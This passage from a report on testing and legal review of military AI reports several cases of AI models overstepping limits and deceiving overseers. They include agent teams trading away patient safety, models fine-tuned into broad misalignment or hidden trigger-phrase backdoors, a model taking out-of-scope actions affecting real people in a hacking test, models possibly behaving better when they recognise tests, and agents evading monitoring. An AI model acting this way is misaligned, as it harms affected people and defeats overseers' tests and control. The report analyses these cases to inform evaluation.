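Because it is cheaper, testers often examine one component at a time and infer from the results how the whole system will behave. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues checked this inference for AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They gave a task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and they repeated most set-ups about thirty times with each of five Claude models.

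In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 people, the fewest that could meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost $1,445 on average.

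Teams generally gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A tester could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its general ability or its result on the other.

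An AI model that read the agents' records found a likely reason for the sepsis result. Agents in teams each kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted statistically for about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the news task much less well. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

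A military reviewer who approves an agent after testing it alone has not tested a team of nine, even if the model is unchanged. The gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues found may not be the same size in military systems, because they studied only Claude models on office and software tasks, with goals they had deliberately set in conflict.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Buyers often adapt a general-purpose model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that it can be unsafe for a reviewer to then retest only the task those examples covered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them about programming, in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them.

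The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. In another version of the experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model's behavior did not change broadly. The assistant's implied intentions seem to have mattered more than the subject of the examples.

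Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to unrelated questions were almost always normal when the phrase was absent. Testers who did not know the phrase could have run thousands of trials and still approved the model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later identified a pattern of activity inside such models that was associated with the bad behaviour. They reversed most of the behaviour by training the models on a few hundred good examples. A developer might therefore detect some broad changes by looking inside a model as well as by questioning it, but only if the developer knows which pattern to look for.

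These experiments show that the apparent narrowness of an update is poor evidence that its effects are narrow, which makes it harder to decide when a modified system needs another review. None of them involved a military model, and the training data was deliberately bad, so they do not show that an army would corrupt a model by fine-tuning it on accurate supply reports.

### Systems that may recognise a test

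A reviewer can learn about ordinary equipment from trials partly because the equipment behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A capable model may be able to distinguish a test from real use and behave better during the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the company and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested. The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about real use, and test scores alone are not enough to tell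 which is right.

The same doubt applies to broader claims about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models would pursue aims the company did not intend. The report drew on tests, experience with earlier models and the company's monitoring. The limits it listed included the possibility that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew larger.

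Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

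Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the fault 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would detect the fault only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%, so the reviewer has learned little.

METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. The review also concerned catastrophic harm from a model's own aims rather than ordinary mistakes about depots and ambulances. Its reasoning still implies that a reviewer can no longer rely on an assurance that a system is too limited to do serious harm once the supplier delivers a more capable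 version.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, though better tests may come. It is hard to tell whether a model with good scores has become safer or has only learned to do well on the benchmark. Armed forces that use general-purpose agents face the same problem. It hardly arises for a frozen network that labels vehicles, because such a network has no apparent way to detect that it is on a test range.

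### Fewer uses and a slower release

People who are more optimistic about testing reply that an army can approve a model for one application and test only that, rather than everything the model could do. If the approval fixes seven of the ten conditions, for example by allowing use only in daylight and clear weather, eight combinations remain and the number of trials falls from 307,200 to 2,400.

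A single application can also give testers a realistic sample. An army that wants a model to summarise supply reports probably has many thousands of old ones. If testers draw 30,000 at random and the model makes no serious errors, they can support the claim that its failure rate on similar reports is at most 0.01%. Checking 30,000 summaries would take a lot of work, but the result would be much better evidence than a general benchmark score. The result would no longer apply if next year's reports were very different, or if staff began to paste in captured documents.

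The second reply is that testing can continue after release. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses and an organisation uses it 50,000 times a day, which means five failures a day. If staff check a random 2% of outputs, they will find the first failure after about ten days on average, by which time the model will have failed about 50 times.

A gradual release works better. If the organisation begins with 500 uses a day and staff check all of them, they will catch the first failure that occurs, after about 20 days on average. They will also check half as many outputs each day. This is a sensible way to find reversible failures that no laboratory test would have revealed, such as a bad summary that a colleague can correct.

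Monitoring works only if someone can recognise a failure. Hospital staff will usually find out whether a patient had sepsis. After an air strike, the attacker may never learn whether the dead man was a fighter, particularly if the only evidence was the software's own assessment. A military can therefore monitor a repair-scheduling tool about as well as a company could, but will find it much harder to monitor a system that identifies targets. Even if it discovers a mistake, it cannot undo the harm. In exercises, organisers can recognise mistakes because they know who is playing a fighter, but this again raises the question of how closely an exercise resembles a war.

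### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/n rule assumes that conditions in real use occur in roughly the same proportions as in the trials. This may be true of weather, but it is not true of conditions an enemy can control. For example, a classifier might mislabel one lorry in 10,000, always because of a certain pattern of stripes on the roof. Testers who tried 3,000 random lorries would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failure. If an enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every lorry, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 100%.

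Testers can respond by attacking the system themselves, which engineers call red-teaming. This is valuable, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If a red team finds no weakness in a month, that shows only that any weakness is hard for that team to find in a month, and an enemy may have more time. Civilian developers face attackers too, but most of a chatbot's users are not trying to make it fail, so average failure rates are more informative for chatbots than for systems on a battlefield.

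### Proof instead of trials

Mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling. In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely and prove that a program has it for every input within set limits, including any that an enemy might choose. A separate program checks each step of the proof. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years.

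Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs establish that the compiled test programs will finish normally, without a crash or memory error.

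EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover 239 small test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Even within these limits, testing could not have covered every possible input, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude is opaque and sometimes wrong, but that doesn't matter here because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

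The method works because somebody could write down in advance what the programs must not do. The rule "this program never reads outside its own memory" has an exact meaning in terms of the machine, but "this system never attacks a civilian" does not, because nobody can define a civilian in terms of the numbers that come from a camera. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification and welcome AI's ability to find bugs this way, but think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

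Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, for example that a small image classifier will keep the same label for an image if no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Such a proof rules out deception by small pixel changes, but it would not help with a repainted school bus, where many pixels change by much more. It also does not show that the original label was right.

Proof is therefore most useful for the ordinary software around an AI system. Engineers could prove that a drone's control program never sends a command to fire when the recorded position is outside an approved area or the clock has passed a time limit. In the truck-hunting example, limits like these made a mistaken strike far less likely without any improvement in the classifier. The proof would assume that the recorded position was correct, so engineers would still have to test what happens when an enemy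 sends false satellite signals.

If a model recommends targets, engineers could prove that no recommendation reaches a weapon until a named officer has approved it, but not that the officer would notice a hospital's fuel store on the list. To find that out, the army would have to run trials with its own officers, under realistic time pressure, using lists with planted mistakes.

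## Whether the law can make developers do the foreseeing

An army can test how its officers handle a list of targets, but it has to ask the developer what went into the model that drew up the list. Article 36 binds the army's government but places no duty on the developer. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) describes a gap between technical expertise, which is mostly in industry, and legal obligations, which rest mostly on states.

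Lawmakers can try to close the gap by requiring developers to look for dangers, disclose what they find, or pay if somebody is hurt. Most existing rules concern disclosure or payment, and few specify what a developer must look for.

### What a seller's assurance is worth

Sari and Evans use Britain to show how far the state's duty extends. The government must review a new weapon that it develops or buys, and may also have to review one whose development it funds. It has no duty to review a weapon while a company is developing it independently. Article 36 also concerns only a weapon's use, so a company may legally design a system that no army could lawfully deploy.

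Other British rules do bind companies, though mostly at a late stage. An employee who helps someone commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions can face prosecution. The government also refuses export licences where there is a clear risk that someone will use the goods to commit serious violations, but neither rule requires anyone to test a prototype.

There are good reasons for the ICRC's rule that a buying state may not simply adopt the seller's legal opinion. The seller wants to make a sale, and may not know how the army plans to fight or which treaties bind it. Its evidence can also mislead. Suppose an army will accept a target-recognition system only after 300 trials without a failure. A system that fails 1.2% of the time has less than a 3% chance of passing. But if the seller runs ten batches of 300 trials, perhaps with slightly different settings, there is about a 24% chance that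 at least one batch will have no failures. The seller could then show the army only that batch, misleading it without reporting a false figure. The army therefore needs to see every result or run its own trials.

Goussac and Liivoja list obstacles to getting such information, and these need different remedies. A confidentiality agreement can protect many trade secrets, since a reviewer has no reason to pass them to a competitor. It helps less with liability, because a claimant's lawyer may later obtain a supplier's written description of a weakness.

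Classification can block information in both directions. If the army is not allowed to tell an uncleared engineer how a system failed on an operation, the engineer cannot look for the cause. Giving a few of the supplier's staff security clearance would help. Lack of expertise is harder to notice, because a reviewer who receives hundreds of pages of test results may not realise that the most important test is missing. A state can hire experts who would notice the gap, but it has to compete with the developers for them.

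### Procurement contracts

A contract is the most direct way for the state to bind a developer, because it can include any term the developer will accept. It can require particular tests, disclosure of all the results, notice of updates and access for the state's own evaluators. These terms oblige the developer to look for effects in advance and report what it finds. If the developer only promises that the product works, the contract gives the state little more than compensation after the product fails.

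According to Sari and Evans, British forces now acquire AI in two ways. Traditionally, the Ministry of Defence describes what it needs and companies bid to build it, so lawyers can put legal requirements into the specification. Increasingly, companies develop products with private money and then offer them for sale. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises that “we don’t wait for our customers to tell us what they need”.

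By the time a government lawyer sees an AI product, changing it may be expensive. The ministry then has to pay for a redesign, accept restrictions that make the product less useful, or do without it. Sari and Evans expect people to call for looser readings of the law instead when the need is urgent.

Companies have a commercial reason to make products that can be used lawfully, since customers that obey the law will not buy any others. But most British AI firms are small, and many have no lawyers of their own. Even a good lawyer could not fully advise them, because each state decides how it interprets its legal obligations and the British Ministry of Defence has published little about its interpretation. One section of its directive on military AI has almost fifty paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. The ministry also expects developers to get their own legal advice.

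Sari and Evans want the ministry to turn its obligations into performance requirements for particular uses, and to give companies someone to ask about them. This would make it much easier for developers to foresee legal problems, but the ministry would have to foresee some of them first. For example, an engineer can test whether a model distinguishes military fuel stores from civilian ones 99.9% of the time, but somebody in the ministry has to think of fuel stores before that requirement can appear in a contract.

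Liability rules affect what a supplier tells the buyer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a US Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash claimed the escape hatch was badly designed. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The warning requirement encourages disclosure, but it covers only known dangers and so gives the supplier no reason to look for more. A company that sells a general-purpose model off the shelf might not be able to use this defence, because there may be no precise specifications for the government to approve.

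### Duties under EU law

The EU's new product liability directive gives injured people a way to obtain a developer's records. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, a manufacturer may have to compile existing information into a new document, but it does not have to run new tests. The duty to disclose begins only after somebody has been hurt. A weapons reviewer cannot use this procedure, because it exists for people claiming compensation.

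The AI Act comes closer to requiring foresight. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of their evaluations. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum that this information must cover, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policies and the origin of its training data. The list does not include test results, so a company that builds a medical assistant on the model could receive every listed item without learning how often the model fails.

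Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose systemic risk. They must look for dangers by evaluating their models, which includes deliberately trying to make them fail, and by assessing systemic risks. They must also reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

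These duties concern large-scale harm, so a provider could fulfil them without finding out whether its model misreads a fuel report. Because the Act does not cover purely military systems, an army that builds a targeting tool on a civilian model probably has no right to the documentation. It can still ask for the documentation in the contract, and the supplier should already have written it.

### Three American state laws

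California and New York have passed similar laws, *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Most of their definitions are identical. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Most of the heavier duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

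These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has to cover how they decide that a model's abilities are dangerous, what they do about it, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
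| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each listed topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
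| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Neither law defines "foreseeable". In practice, the developer makes the first judgement about which risks meet the definition, and a risk it has not thought of is unlikely to appear in its framework. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful targeting by the US military.

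The reporting duty has similar limits. The attack on Hugging Face was one of the most serious known losses of control, but it was not reported to have injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. It might count as a critical safety incident if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring and so materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, neither law would require a report of such an attack.

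The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million. New York can also penalise developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise as little as the list of topics allows. New York's law gives injured people no new right to sue.

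Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, which no earlier state law required. An audit can show that a developer ran the tests it promised, but it can reveal missing tests only if the auditor may question the choice of tests.

### Foresight or paperwork

Outsiders can rarely compare what a developer publishes about its risks with what it knows. METR has made this comparison at Anthropic for how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters to reviewers because it makes test results go out of date sooner.

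In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion on this subject. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. Such a report could still satisfy a legal duty to publish an assessment, because the state laws do not set a standard of proof.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two but it added that a figure above two was plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out much of the doubt. California and New York both ban false or misleading statements, but these bans might not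 cover that kind of omission, particularly because they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. If that is right, an army that reviews a supplier's model once a year now faces about two years' worth of change at the old rate.

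METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss.

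The published evidence leaves much room for disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main benchmark analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe. But full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

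METR's access to internal data produced a warning that Anthropic's public report had not given. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is fairly good evidence that an outsider with such access can improve on a developer's published assessment, but it covers only one company and one question, which concerned the pace of research rather than a weapon's effects.

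No law required Anthropic to give METR access. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had promised stronger outside assessment the month before and had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A developer can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient, and a developer with more to hide may never offer it.

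### Who can see what

Developers can fairly object that they cannot foresee everything, because they often cannot see how customers use their models. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, for example, and a company that gives away its model's weights may not even know who its users are. Watching customers more closely would also create problems, since a hospital or an intelligence agency has good reasons to keep its requests private.

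Developers also argue that disclosure can do harm. Anthropic says some safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse is clear for some facts. Publishing the pattern of roof stripes that makes a classifier mislabel lorries, for example, would help an enemy far more than it would help the public.

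Customers can answer that they know even less about the model than the developer knows about them. An army can watch its own staff, but it cannot find out from outside what data the developer used or which tests the developer abandoned. Few people are asking for the exact pattern of stripes to be published. The army that uses the classifier needs to know the pattern so that it can test for it, but the public may only need to know that the army's reviewers have seen the test results.

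The law already uses this kind of confidential disclosure. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. A developer must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Both states exempt the confidential summaries of internal risks from public records requests. But a summary is a weak basis for checking a developer's reasoning, and neither law requires the developer to send the state its underlying test data.

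Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, sees a danger in relying on confidential judgement. Without settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, an auditor has little to verify, and researchers cannot develop standards from evidence they are not allowed to see. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and as many results as possible. It applies less to a target-recognition system, because statisticians already know how to judge a set of trials and an enemy would benefit from reading the results.

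### A division of labour

If no party can foresee every effect, the law could require each one to foresee what it is in a position to know and to tell the others. There is often an integrator between the developer and the user, which is the company or government office that builds the model into a product for a particular job.

| Party | What it is placed to foresee | What it should tell the others |
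|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults that appear in many tasks, gaps in the training data, effects of an update | Known failures, test results, notice of new versions |
| Integrator | How the model behaves with the product's other software and its interface | Which tasks and conditions it tested, and which it did not |
| User | What staff will do with the product, and where | New uses, wrong outputs, changes in the surroundings |

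The parties have to share what they know. In the case of the army that bombed a hospital's fuel store after its model listed the store as a military depot, the developer knew it had tuned the model only on the army's own reports. Whoever installed the tool knew it would accept any question. By July, the targeting team knew it was using captured reports to choose targets. Each fact seems harmless alone, but a reviewer who had all three would have had good reason to test whether the model could recognise a civilian fuel store.

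Existing law covers this chain unevenly. The American state laws concentrate on the developer. A note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), points out that companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. The AI Act also places duties on an integrator that turns a general model into a high-risk system. Far fewer laws require users to report failures to developers, and in the military, classification may forbid it.

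Someone also has to put the information together, and for a civilian product the integrator is usually the best choice, because it chose the task and deals with both the developer and the customer. A three-person integrator may not be able to do this well, which is a reason to make developers supply their test results in a form that small firms can use.

The state's reviewer has to foresee the effects of a weapon or a targeting tool, since no contract can transfer the duty under Article 36. The reviewer can make approval depend on disclosure, and treat a supplier's refusal to share test results as a reason to restrict or reject the system. That threat works best when the army can buy from someone else. A small state that depends on one of a few suppliers might do better to negotiate alongside its allies, who need much the same test results, though each state would still have to carry out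 its own review.
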